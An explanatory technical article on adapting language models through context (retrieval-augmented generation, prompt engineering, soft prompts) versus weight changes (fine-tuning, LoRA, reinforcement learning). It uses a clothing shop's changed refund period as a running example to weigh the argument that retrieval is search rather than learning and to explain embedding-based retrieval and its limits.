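# Retrieval and Prompting as Search, and When a Model's Weights Must Change

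## Weights, context and the two ways to change what a model says

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The *weights* (or parameters) are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. The *context* is all the text, and in some models the images and sound, that the model receives for one response. This includes the user's question, the operator's instructions, and any examples, notes or documents that come with them.

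Changing a language model's weights or its context can change its answer. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means finding documents relevant to a question and putting them in the context before the model answers. *Prompt engineering* means rewriting the instructions and examples in the context until the answers improve. Neither method changes the weights, so some researchers describe both as a search for the right text rather than as learning. *Fine-tuning* and other kinds of further training do change the weights. Anyone who builds a product on a language model has to choose between these methods, or combine them, each time a fact goes out of date or the model proves bad at a task.

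Suppose a clothing shop has for years given customers 30 days to return goods. In November 2026 it cuts the period to 14 days. A customer then asks the shop's chatbot how long they have to return a coat.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Models work on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

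Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, use a compact notation for this:

π_θ(y | c, x)

It stands for the probability that a model with weights θ produces the answer y, given the context c and the question or task x. Strictly speaking the question is part of the context too. Giving it a letter of its own makes it possible to hold the question fixed and vary everything around it. Since the model produces one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is a product, with one factor for each token:

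π_θ(y | c, x) = p_θ(y₁ | c, x) × p_θ(y₂ | c, x, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | c, x, y₁, y₂) × …

The answer to the coat question depends almost entirely on one factor, the probability of the token after "You have", which gives the number of days. Suppose that with c empty, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "30" and 0.04 to "14", with the rest spread over other tokens. (These figures are invented, but the shape is realistic.) The shop needs to swap those two probabilities. Since the customer chooses x, the shop can change only c or the weights.

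### Where the weights come from

In *pretraining*, developers start with random weights and run the model over a very large amount of text. At each position, they compare the model's prediction with the token that comes next. They measure the error with the *loss*, L, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.90 and about 3.2 when it is 0.04.

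Training lowers the loss by small steps, each of the form

θ′ = θ − η∇L

The symbol ∇L, the gradient, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Subtracting the gradient moves every weight in the direction that makes the right token more likely, with the most influential weights moving furthest. The learning rate η keeps the steps small. Mirtaheri and colleagues set theirs to 0.00001 and used a refinement of the rule that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Pretraining repeats this update over trillions of tokens.

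Each training step slightly changes many weights rather than storing a sentence in its own place. The same weights help produce answers on other subjects, so training on something new can damage what a model could already do. The model learned the shop's old 30-day refund period through many such changes, as it trained on copies of the shop's website and customers' posts that mentioned it.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with a cutoff of 18 May, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. So even a model released in the same month as the shop's new policy has no trace of it in its weights.

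Knowledge cutoff dates are less exact than they look. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the published description of one of Google's faster models, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some fields. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of specifications, lists that model's knowledge cutoff as February 2025. Such gaps probably arise because people keep writing about an event for months or years afterwards, so the training data includes relatively little about the final months it covers.

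### What can go into the context

A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including its own answer. According to TrustList, GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million. A million tokens is very roughly 700,000 English words, so the shop's entire policy manual would fit easily. A bank or hospital with millions of documents has too many to fit, so a person or a program must choose which ones to include.

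The context can hold documents, instructions and worked examples. Given three sample replies in the shop's house style, a model will usually write a fourth in the same style. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, meaning improvement on a task that comes from what is in the context, without any change of weights. It needs no training run and works at once. But Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations*, a comparison of ways to adapt a model, that it can be unstable, because rewording the instructions or reordering the examples can change the results.

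The context can also hold notes from earlier sessions. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) describes how this usually works. Software saves entries to an outside store during one session. In a later session, it searches the store for entries similar to the new request and pastes them into the context. In the Reflexion system, the entries are the model's written criticisms of its own attempts, and in Voyager they are pieces of code the model can reuse.

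### The refund period, changed both ways

The shop's quickest remedy is to publish a new policy page ("You may return goods within 14 days of delivery") and have its software paste that page into the context above the customer's question. The probability of "14" might jump from 0.04 to 0.97 without any change to the weights. The weights already contained a general tendency to make an answer agree with the text that precedes it, which comes from pretraining on documents where later sentences depend on earlier ones.

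The other remedy is fine-tuning. The shop writes a few hundred questions about returns, each with a correct answer that mentions 14 days, and its engineers run gradient steps on them. At the token that gives the number of days, the model assigns each possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the right token and p for every other token, where p is the token's current probability. At the start, "14" has a probability of 0.04 and "30" has a probability of 0.90, so the update pushes the score of "14" up with a strength of 0.96 and the score of "30" down with a strength of 0.90. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to those scores, and the weights change accordingly. As the probability of "14" approaches 1, the updates shrink towards zero and the engineers stop training.

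A customer who asked the question on either system would see the same reply. To tell the two apart, the shop can take the policy page away and ask again:

| | Policy page in context | Policy page removed |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights θ | 14 days | 30 days |
| Fine-tuned weights θ′ | 14 days | 14 days |

When the page is removed from the context, the model with the old weights no longer gives the correct answer, but the fine-tuned model still does. The table assumes that both methods work, but either can fail. A model can overlook or misread a page, and a model fine-tuned on one phrasing of a fact may not recall it under another.

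Xu and colleagues sort every technique for changing a model's output by whether it updates the weights, θ, or the context. They distinguish the two by persistence, since a change to θ remains even when the text that taught it is withheld. For a system that only adds to its stored notes, they write θ_t = θ_0, meaning that the weights in session t are the same as they were at installation, however many notes the system has stored.

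A model with fixed weights, called a *frozen model*, can apply a rule it finds in its context as well as copy from it. Suppose the context includes a page that sets a 14-day limit on returns. A customer who received a coat on 3 November asks on 20 November whether it can go back. The page doesn't answer that exact question, but a capable model will work out that 17 days have passed and that the limit is 14. It can do this only while the page is in its context.

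Persistence can be a drawback for the shop. Suppose the shop goes back to 30 days for the January sales. Once someone edits the page, the model with the old weights gets the next answer right because the page is in its context. The fine-tuned model, asked without the page, keeps answering "14" until somebody trains it again or undoes the training.

### Kinds of weight change

Fine-tuning is further training of a model's weights on a chosen set of examples or rewards. If the shop instead trained the model on its new web pages as plain text, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, that would be *continued pretraining*. *Knowledge editing* is a narrower method that changes a few weights to replace a single fact. Xu and colleagues cite Meng and others, who in 2022 traced factual associations to particular layers inside a model and in 2023 edited thousands of facts by changing weights.

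Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, has 671 billion of them. Ostermann and colleagues count the hardware this requires among the main costs of full fine-tuning. Many engineers therefore train a *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) *adapter*, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. If W is one of them, the adapted model uses W + BA in its place, and training changes only the two thin matrices B and A. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, which is about 16.8 million weights, thin matrices of width 32 add 262,144 weights, under 2 per cent as many. The method assumes that the change a task requires is simple enough for these thin matrices to represent. As long as the engineers keep the adapter separate, they can remove it to restore the original model.

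The training signal can be a score instead of a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and the weight update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. One widely used form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses its predictions as the score.

In *GRPO*, or group relative policy optimisation, the model tries the same task several times, and an attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. Mirtaheri and colleagues use groups of 16. If 4 attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1 while 12 fail and earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed ones, with a cap on how far one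 update can go. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. This makes GRPO a poor tool for the shop's problem, because a model that answers "30" all 16 times earns the same reward each time.

Some methods fit the division between θ and c less neatly. A *soft prompt* is a sequence of vectors that engineers tune by gradient descent and feed to a frozen model in place of words. It enters the model where the context does, but it comes from training. *Steering* changes the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) instead of its weights or context. Engineers run the model on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", record the difference in activations, and add that difference back in while the model processes other text. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering should count as a form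 of adaptation alongside prompting and fine-tuning. The properties they list for it are broad, such as tone and safety, rather than specific facts such as a number on a policy page.

Mirtaheri and colleagues describe the tradeoffs of each main route. Text in the context is available for the next task and leaves the weights unchanged, but the window is finite, its entries compete with one another, and the model must reprocess them all each time it answers. Knowledge in the weights takes up no room in the window, but adding it takes substantial resources, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another.

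Users of a model cannot always change its weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's specification page, lists fine-tuning as unsupported, and TrustList reports the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. A shop that wants either model for its chatbot can change only the context. To change weights, it would need a model whose maker sells fine-tuning as a service, or one whose weights anybody can download, such as the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model that Mirtaheri and colleagues used in their experiments.

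## Why retrieval and prompting are called search, and the objections

Retrieval and prompting are called "search" because they select a context for a model without changing its weights, θ. The model gives answer y to question x in context c with probability π_θ(y | c, x). Since θ is frozen, this probability is fixed for every answer, question and context, even contexts that nobody has written yet. If we picture these probabilities as a table with a row for each context, engineers who work only on the context can choose a row but can't change any entry.

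If they can score the model's answers, their job is to find

c* = argmax_{c ∈ C} E[R(y)], with y drawn from π_θ(y | c, x)

C is the set of texts the engineers could put in the context. R(y) is the score of an answer y, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E[R(y)] is the average score over the answers the model might give. "Argmax" means the text with the highest average score. Finding the best candidate in a set is a search. This search leaves θ unchanged, so on this view the model has learned nothing from what the engineers found.

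The clothing shop cut its refund period from 30 days to 14. Suppose the model answers "14" with a probability of 0.04 with no page, 0.04 with the shop's page on shoe care, 0.01 with last year's returns page and 0.97 with the new one. (These figures are invented.) The new page is therefore c*. In retrieval, C is a store of documents, and the search runs again for each question. In prompt engineering, C is the set of possible instructions, and the engineers want one instruction that scores well on average over many questions.

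Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025) give a more general version in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*. They divide the context into parts, including instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool descriptions, records of earlier sessions and the user's request. The search is for the best set of functions to fetch, select and arrange these parts within the model's length limit. They describe ordinary prompt engineering as "manual or automated search over a string space", where a string is any sequence of characters.

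That space is far too large to go through, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible instructions of 20 tokens. Retrieval has fewer candidates, but the shop's software doesn't have the right answer when the customer asks, so it can't compute R. It has to use a substitute, such as how similar each page is to the question, and last year's returns page may be just as similar as this year's. Mei and colleagues define the ideal choice as the text that carries the most information about the right answer, given the question.

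### Programs, memos and filing cabinets

OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3 was titled *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* because the model did better at a task when its prompt contained a few solved examples. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, an early statement of the view that prompting is search, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) replied that these examples often served for "task location", meaning that they indicated which of the model's existing skills to use rather than teaching it the task. Nobody could learn French from ten sentences, so a model that translates well after reading ten must already have the vocabulary and grammar in its weights.

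If so, a good enough description of the task should work without examples. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation with two sizes of GPT-3. One prompt contained only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon. Another introduced a "masterful French translator". The BLEU scores below measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
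|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colon prompt, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Colon prompt, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colon prompt, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

For each model, at least one prompt without examples scored higher than OpenAI's format with ten examples. Adding a single example to the colon prompt made the translations worse, apparently because GPT-3 continued the example as if it were the start of a story. But the evidence is thin. It covers only one task, which favours the argument because GPT-3's training data certainly included French. OpenAI had also reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run that test, and their reruns of OpenAI's one-example prompt scored well below the published figures.

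*How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (Chollet, 2023) generalizes the idea, starting from word2vec, a 2013 system that represented words as vectors. Adding a particular vector to the one for "king" gave a point close to "queen", and the same vector worked for other male and female pairs, although nobody had trained the system to do this. Chollet suggests that a language model contains millions of far more complicated transformations of this kind, which he calls "vector programs", and that a prompt is a query to this database of programs. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are the key that selects a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs.

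This database is continuous, unlike an ordinary one. If the user writes "rephrase" instead of "rewrite", the query retrieves a neighbouring program that behaves almost the same way. There is no reason to expect the first wording to retrieve the best program, so people have to try several, much as they try different keywords in Google. The model can also interpolate between items in its training data, so users can get more out of it than its developers put in, though some of what they get is false. Chollet offers the database only as one of several useful mental models, and he doesn't test it. It explains why wording matters better than it shows that nothing new can come from a context.

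Xu and colleagues apply the argument to agents that keep notes. They compare a person who writes a lesson in a diary, and benefits only after opening it at the right page, with a person who has absorbed the lesson and can use it anywhere. They argue that an agent with a notes store is like the diarist, and that treating its notes as learning is a category error. They call such an agent a "frozen novice" and support the comparison with a 1981 study by Chi and others. In that study, beginners in physics sorted problems by visible features such as inclined planes, while experts sorted them by principles such as the conservation of energy. The experts had reorganised what they knew, which Xu and colleagues distinguish from storing more of it. They still call notes stores the right choice for a shipped product, because people can inspect, correct and delete the notes.

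Aubakirova and Bornstein, investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, make a similar case in *Why We Need Continual Learning* (2026). They imagine an infinite filing cabinet that holds every fact, perfectly indexed, and say it has learned nothing because it never had to compress what it holds. A model has to compress during training because its weights can't store all the training text, so it picks up patterns that carry over to new cases. The essay also surveys start-ups that are trying to let models keep learning after release, so Aubakirova and Bornstein have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They still accept that systems built on context work.

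### Training is also a search, and some prompts are trained

Developers train a model by looking for good weights among all possible weights. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, write training and prompt tuning with the same loss:

training: min over θ of E[L_θ(data)]

prompt tuning: min over s of E[L_θ(data | s)]

Here s is a prefix that comes before the data. Training searches over θ, while prompt tuning searches over s with θ fixed. If prompting didn't count as learning because it is a search, training wouldn't count either.

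Some prompting follows gradients computed from examples, as training does. Engineers tune the vectors of soft prompts by gradient descent to lower a loss. So if a defender of the argument answers that the two searches work differently because prompting is trial and error, that answer doesn't cover soft prompts.

Genewein and colleagues compared soft prompts with ordinary ones on a task simple enough that the best possible predictions can be calculated exactly. They trained networks to predict sequences of coin flips, using a new coin with a random bias for each sequence. After h heads in n flips, the best prediction gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), and the trained networks came close to this. The researchers then froze the weights and looked for a six-item prefix that would prepare a network for a coin that landed heads 20 per cent of the time.

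Six flips allow only 64 possible prefixes, so the researchers tried them all. None was good enough, because the formula gives an estimate of 2/8, or 0.25, for one head in six flips and 1/8, or 0.125, for no heads. Either estimate also shifts as real flips come in, because six flips are weak evidence. The researchers then replaced the six symbols with six vectors of 128 numbers each and tuned these 768 numbers by gradient descent. With this soft prompt in front of the data, the frozen network predicted the coin as well as a predictor given the coin's bias from the start.

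Extracting information from many thousands of example sequences and storing it in 768 tuned numbers is learning by any ordinary standard of machine learning. It also doesn't fit the idea that prompts only locate existing skills, because it can work on a network that has no learned skills. Genewein and colleagues tuned soft prompts for a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, whose weights were still random. With these prompts, the network's predictions were close to the best possible for sequences of up to 50 coin flips, the length used in tuning, and got rapidly worse beyond that length.

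A second task in the same experiments also supports the search argument. Half its sequences came from a coin that landed heads 20 per cent of the time, and half from one that landed heads 80 per cent of the time. No prefix got the trained networks to the best possible score, and neither did soft prompts of 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning succeeded, as did a LoRA adapter on the Transformer. Prefixes failed because the trained network treats them as evidence about a single coin. More evidence narrows its estimate to one bias, but this task requires it to keep exactly two biases possible. Changing the weights altered how the network used evidence, which no prefix did.

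Both kinds of search can therefore involve learning from data, but they reach different sets of behaviours. It is unclear how far the limit applies to large models. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly what range of tasks these models were trained on, so it is hard to say which new tasks fall outside it.

### The model and its notes as one system

The search argument is about the model, but a customer uses a model connected to a store of documents and notes. In 1983, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined learning as any change that lets a system do better the next time it faces the same task or a similar one. He also described it as a lasting change in a system's capacity to adapt. Neither definition requires the change to be in any particular component.

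*Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that keeps a library of written skills, shows how a system can change while its model doesn't. Given a task, the agent retrieves a relevant skill, uses it, and then revises the library in the light of what happened. With slightly simplified notation, its behaviour is

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s when its memory is M. On the right, μ is the probability that the agent retrieves entry c, and p is the frozen model's probability of taking action a after reading it. Suppose the shop's chatbot has a single note on handling complaints and settles 30 per cent of them with it. It then writes a better note that settles 70 per cent, and retrieves the new note four times out of five and the old one otherwise. Its success rate rises to 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.70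 = 0.62. The function p has not changed, but the system's success rate has more than doubled, so by Simon's definition it has learned.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, compares them to a person with a shopping list. The list doesn't enlarge the person's memory, but it lets them do more than they could without it.

Simon's definition may be too broad. Scott (1983), in *Learning*, pointed out that a man who puts a new blade in his razor will shave better the next time, but nobody would say he had learned anything. The definition also leaves out things that people call learning. A reader who finds out that Scott was born on a Tuesday has learned something, though it will probably never improve the reader's performance at any task. Scott proposed instead that a system learns when it builds a retrievable representation of its past interactions with its environment.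 A representation is retrievable, in his sense, if the system itself can find and interpret it.

Scott's definition counts only some uses of retrieval as learning, because it separates facts that a designer supplies from what a system acquires through experience. When the shop's staff write a new policy page and put it in the document store, the chatbot has learned nothing in Scott's sense, and the page is rather like the new razor blade. When the chatbot records what went wrong in a conversation and consults the record later, it has learned. The infinite filing cabinet doesn't meet the definition on its own, because it can't read its files, but a cabinet connected to a language model that files its own experiences would.

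Xu and colleagues don't dispute that the whole system improves; their claim is about the model inside it, which they call the generator. The shop's chatbot has learned something, although the model inside it has learned nothing, and much of the disagreement comes from people calling both "the AI".

### Writing the context as well as choosing it

"Search" suggests that the right text already exists and only has to be found. The word suits retrieving a policy page, but it fits badly when the model writes the text. In *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026), one agent writes and improves a context that a second agent uses to carry out tasks. The shop could do something similar by having a model read 200 complaints and write down what they have in common. The model might produce the rule "Ask whether the label is still attached before promising a refund", which appears in none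 of the complaints.

Such a rule also weakens the argument about compression. The model has reduced 200 conversations to one sentence that applies to the next customer, which a filing cabinet never has to do. Aubakirova and Bornstein acknowledge that most agent software compresses context in some way. They would prefer the model to learn to do it directly, but that is an argument about which kind of compression works better. Xu and colleagues accept that a rule in the context can apply to new cases as well as a rule in the weights. They still call an agent that tidies and condenses its notes "a well-organized novice", because it loses the rule if the notes go missing.

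Letting C include every possible text would keep the word "search" but make it too broad. Writing the rule would count as finding it among all the strings of that length, and writing a novel would count as search for the same reason.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, show how much such a search could cover by proving that a single Transformer with fixed weights can compute anything that any computer can, given the right prompt. In their construction, the prompt spells out a program as a list of elementary instructions, such as "move one cell left" and "write 1". The network carries out the instructions one at a time and writes down each step, using this output to keep track of its place. They designed the network by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that any commercial model can do the same, but it shows that a fixed set of behaviours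 needn't be small. Finding the right prompt for their network amounts to writing a computer program, which people don't usually describe as merely looking something up, even though the processor stays the same.

### Retrievers that learn

The program that decides which pages to show the model is often a neural network with trained weights of its own, and some agents learn from experience how to manage their notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) traces this development. In early systems, engineers set the rules for storing and summarising by hand, and the system couldn't learn from its mistakes. The more recent Memory-R1 treats memory operations as actions and trains the policy that chooses among them.

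Xu and colleagues concede the point. They say that with a fixed retrieval policy, better retrieval only improves what reaches the context. But if experience changes the policy and the change lasts, the policy is itself a channel of learning and belongs with θ. The notation then needs separate weights for the generator and the retriever, and either set can be frozen while the other is updated.

The shop could see the difference by replacing all its documents with those of a sister company. Suppose its retriever has learned from thousands of conversations that a page's date matters when a customer asks about refunds. After the swap, the retriever would still rank recent pages higher for those questions, but any improvement that depended on the old documents would be gone. Calling retrieval "search and not learning" is accurate only for a system whose retriever has also stopped changing.

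### What the search argument can still establish

After these objections, "search" no longer separates prompting from training, and "learning" doesn't belong only to systems whose weights change. What remains is a narrower claim that Xu and colleagues themselves put forward: whatever a frozen model gains from a text disappears when the text is withheld. This follows directly from the equation θ_t = θ₀. If c₀ is the context without any notes, then

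π_θt(y | c₀, x) = π_θ₀(y | c₀, x)

for every question and every answer.

The claim holds no matter how well the model uses its context. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a context has mathematically the same effect as a small change to some of the weights, but the equivalent change lasts only while the context is there. The claim also covers soft prompts, because removing the tuned vectors restores the model's earlier behavior.

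One might object that engineers can withhold weights too. Unloading a LoRA adapter removes whatever the model gained from it, yet Xu and colleagues count a persistent adapter as part of θ, so being removable can't be what makes text different. The difference is that, in ordinary use, a loaded adapter acts on every question without anyone having to select it for that question. A note helps only if the software finds it, it fits in the context window and the model uses it. The shop's chatbot can give the right refund period to a thousand customers and then tell the next one "30 days" because that customer used an odd phrase and the search missed the page.

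The narrow claim doesn't establish how well a frozen model can perform while it has the text. Stronger conclusions need further assumptions. Xu and colleagues derive one about the number of examples each method needs, but only by assuming a limit on what the model can work out from its context. *Position* (2026), which argues for giving agents several kinds of memory, holds that a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its data or in what users need. That may be right, but it is a claim about performance, and only experiments can support it.

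Xu and colleagues propose such an experiment. An agent would work in some field for many sessions and meet its concepts only one at a time. It would then take a test whose questions combine two or more of those concepts in new ways. The researchers would compare four versions built on the same model: one that retrieves records of past sessions, one that retrieves written rules, one that trains its weights on its experience, and one that does both retrieval and training. Each would get the same number of examples and the same computing power, and each would take the test both with its notes and with the relevant ones removed.

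Nobody needs to test the two frozen versions without notes, because without the relevant text they must score the same as if they had never acquired it. The open question is whether they can match the trained versions when they have their notes. Xu and colleagues say their claim about performance would be false in any field where frozen systems consistently matched trained ones, and that retrieval might be enough there. They haven't run this comparison on a leading model.

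## How retrieval finds text for a model

A frozen model can use a document only if the document reaches its context. In a RAG system, this depends on the *retriever*, a program that searches a store of documents and returns a few passages for each question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name RAG and a design whose main steps are still in use.

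### From documents to an answer

Software does much of the retrieval work before anyone asks a question. It first splits the documents into passages, or *chunks*, because a whole manual covers too many subjects to compare usefully with one question. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

Splitting a document into chunks can separate a figure from the text needed to interpret it. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, measured this in a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. Its tables give some amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million), and the header that names the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure. When they split the report into chunks of 800 characters, 67.4 per cent of the chunks with figures lost their unit, so a reader could misread an amount by a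 factor of 100. A splitter that copied headers into each chunk reduced this to 0.3 per cent with chunks of 2,000 characters, but 28.9 per cent of the chunks still had no heading showing the year of their figures.

A neural network called an *encoder* then turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Developers train encoders on questions paired with passages that answer them, raising the similarity of matching pairs and lowering that of mismatched ones. The embeddings go into an *index*. Comparing a question with 21 million embeddings one at a time would be slow, so Lewis and colleagues used an index that links each embedding to some of its neighbours. Searching along these links towards the question is fast but occasionally misses the closest passage.

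When a question arrives, an encoder embeds it too, and the index returns the k passages most similar to it. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides by their lengths. Suppose the clothing shop's encoder produced only two numbers per text, and the question about returning a coat became (4, 3), a vector of length 5. Three of the shop's pages might score as follows:

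| Page | Vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's returns page | (12, 5) | 13 | 63 | 0.97 |
| New returns page | (3, 4) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| Shoe care | (−5, 12) | 13 | 16 | 0.25 |

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. If the shop's software retrieves only one page, the customer gets last year's rule. Both returns pages are about sending clothes back, and the cosine measures little besides how closely a page's topic matches the question.

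Many systems run a keyword search alongside the embedding search. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight, which makes it good at finding exact terms such as product codes. Its scores aren't on the same scale as cosines, so software often merges the two lists by rank. In *reciprocal rank fusion*, a passage's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists. A passage ranked second in both lists scores 2/62, or 0.0323, just above the 0.0320 for a passage ranked first in one list and fourth in the other.

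A *reranker* can then reorder the best candidates. The encoder embedded each page before the question was asked, but a reranker processes the question and a passage together, so it can detect that one returns page has a later date. It is too slow to run on millions of passages but fast enough for a few dozen. Finally, the software pastes the top passages into the context with the question, and the model writes its answer.

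### The original formula and how it was trained

Lewis and colleagues treated the choice of passage as uncertain. In their main version, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p_η(z | x) × p_θ(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the top k passages z. The retriever, with weights η, gives each passage a probability p_η(z | x) proportional to the exponential of the dot product between the passage's embedding and the embedding of the question x. The generator, with weights θ, reads one passage at a time and gives the answer y a probability p_θ(y | x, z).

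Suppose the shop's retriever returns both returns pages and gives each a probability of 0.5. As before, the model answers "14" with a probability of 0.97 after reading the new page and 0.01 after reading the old one. The system as a whole then answers "14" with a probability of

0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.49

The researchers trained both parts by lowering −log p(y | x) on questions with known answers. The training data did not mark the right passage for each question, but the formula includes how much each passage contributes to the probability of the correct answer. The new page supplies 0.485 of the total 0.49, or 99 per cent, although the retriever gave it a probability of only 50 per cent. The update therefore raises the new page's score in proportion to the difference, 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, and lowers the old page's score by the same amount. It does this by changing the question encoder's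 weights so that the embeddings of similar questions move closer to the new page's embedding. Lewis and colleagues kept the passage encoder fixed because any change to it would have made the 21 million stored embeddings out of date.

Their generator had 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the system answered 44.5 per cent exactly right. T5, a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 34.5 per cent. The generator's weights still contributed. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system still got 11.8 per cent of those questions right.

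A second version of the system could rely on a different passage for each token. While writing a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on one passage to start the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another to start *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, it no longer favoured either passage. When the researchers gave the words "The Sun" to the same generator without retrieval, it completed the title, so the passage had mainly indicated which book to name.

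Most later systems leave the generator frozen, often because it is a commercial model whose weights the engineers can't access. They typically use a ready-made embedding model as well, so no part of the system learns from the questions it receives, although engineers can still update its facts by replacing the documents. These systems also drop the sum and instead paste all k passages into a single context, so the model's answer follows π_θ(y | c, x) with c = (z₁, …, z_k). This helps with the shop's problem, because a model with both returns pages in its context can compare their dates.

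### What one vector per text can't do

Suppose the shop's four pages on returns, delivery, gift cards and shoe care have two-dimensional embeddings that point north, east, south and west. The two pages nearest to any question are always neighbours. A customer who wants to return something bought with a gift card needs the returns and gift card pages, but these point in opposite directions, so no question vector can make them the top two. Moving the pages only changes which pairs can't be the top two. With a third dimension, the pages can sit at the corners of a pyramid with four triangular faces, and any pair can be the top two.

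Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general limit of this kind. Suppose that for every group of k documents out of n, some question should return exactly that group. Suppose also that the lowest-scoring document in the group must beat the best document outside it by at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

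d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups. The reason is that each group needs a question vector of its own. The required gap forces these vectors to lie at least 2γ apart, and a sphere in d dimensions has room for only so many points at that spacing.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for groups of 10, 425 for groups of 100 and 3,296 for groups of 1,000. Common embeddings have between about 768 and 4,096 dimensions. The proven limit therefore constrains requests for large and arbitrary sets of documents but hardly affects a customer who needs two pages.

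Weller and colleagues argue that the practical limit is much tighter. They adjusted vectors directly by gradient descent, without using any text, to make every pair of documents retrievable, and recorded the most documents that vectors of each size could handle. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that 4,096-dimensional vectors would fail at about 250 million documents.

That estimate is doubtful. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) cite a 1985 proof that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough if the gaps can be as small as necessary. Five dimensions would then be enough for pairs in a collection of any size, but the guaranteed gap for a million documents is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. They also prove that the dimension needed for the largest possible gap grows only with the logarithm of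 the number of documents. When they replaced Weller and colleagues' loss function with another, gradient descent found working vectors in far fewer dimensions. So the 250 million figure partly reflects how the vectors were trained.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT out of very simple text. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that one person likes, and each of its 1,000 questions has the form "Who likes apples?" Exactly two documents answer each question. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, and the test uses nearly all of their 1,035 possible pairs.

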